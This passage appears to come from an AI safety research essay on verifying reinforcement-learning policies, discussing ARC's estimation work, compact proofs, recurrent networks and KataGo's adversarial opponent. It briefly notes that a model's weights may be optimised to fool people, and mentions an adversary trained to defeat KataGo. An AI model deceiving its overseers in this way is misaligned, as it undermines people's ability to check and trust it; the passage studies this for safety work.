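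Neither approach has dealt with the loop between a policy and its environment. Suppose a compact proof showed that a policy decides correctly in 95.3% of cases, and the cases at every step followed the distribution in the proof. In the worst case, each mistake falls in a different run, so the guaranteed share of runs without a mistake drops to zero after 22 decisions. In reality, the policy's actions also change which cases it meets, so the distribution in the proof would soon stop matching them.

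A better approach would treat the whole run as one long calculation that alternates between the policy and a model of the environment. An estimator would then have to handle the reuse of the same weights at every step. ARC expects this repetition to make random recurrent networks much harder than the layered ones it has studied, and *Competing with sampling* lists recurrent networks as an open problem. The policies for Sokoban and CoinRun are also trained rather than random, and are far larger than the 432-parameter network that ARC couldn't explain.

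Reinforcement learning has an advantage over language modelling in that people can specify the inputs exactly in some settings, such as the board games and simulated physics that Wu and colleagues mention. For the real world, ARC would learn the distribution of inputs from samples, because a model's weights may have been optimised to fool people but nature has not been. This is reasonable for learning how often a lamp is on, but not for an opponent that trains against the policy, as KataGo's adversary did. For KataGo, the examiners would have had to specify a range of opponents broad enough to include some that build rings.
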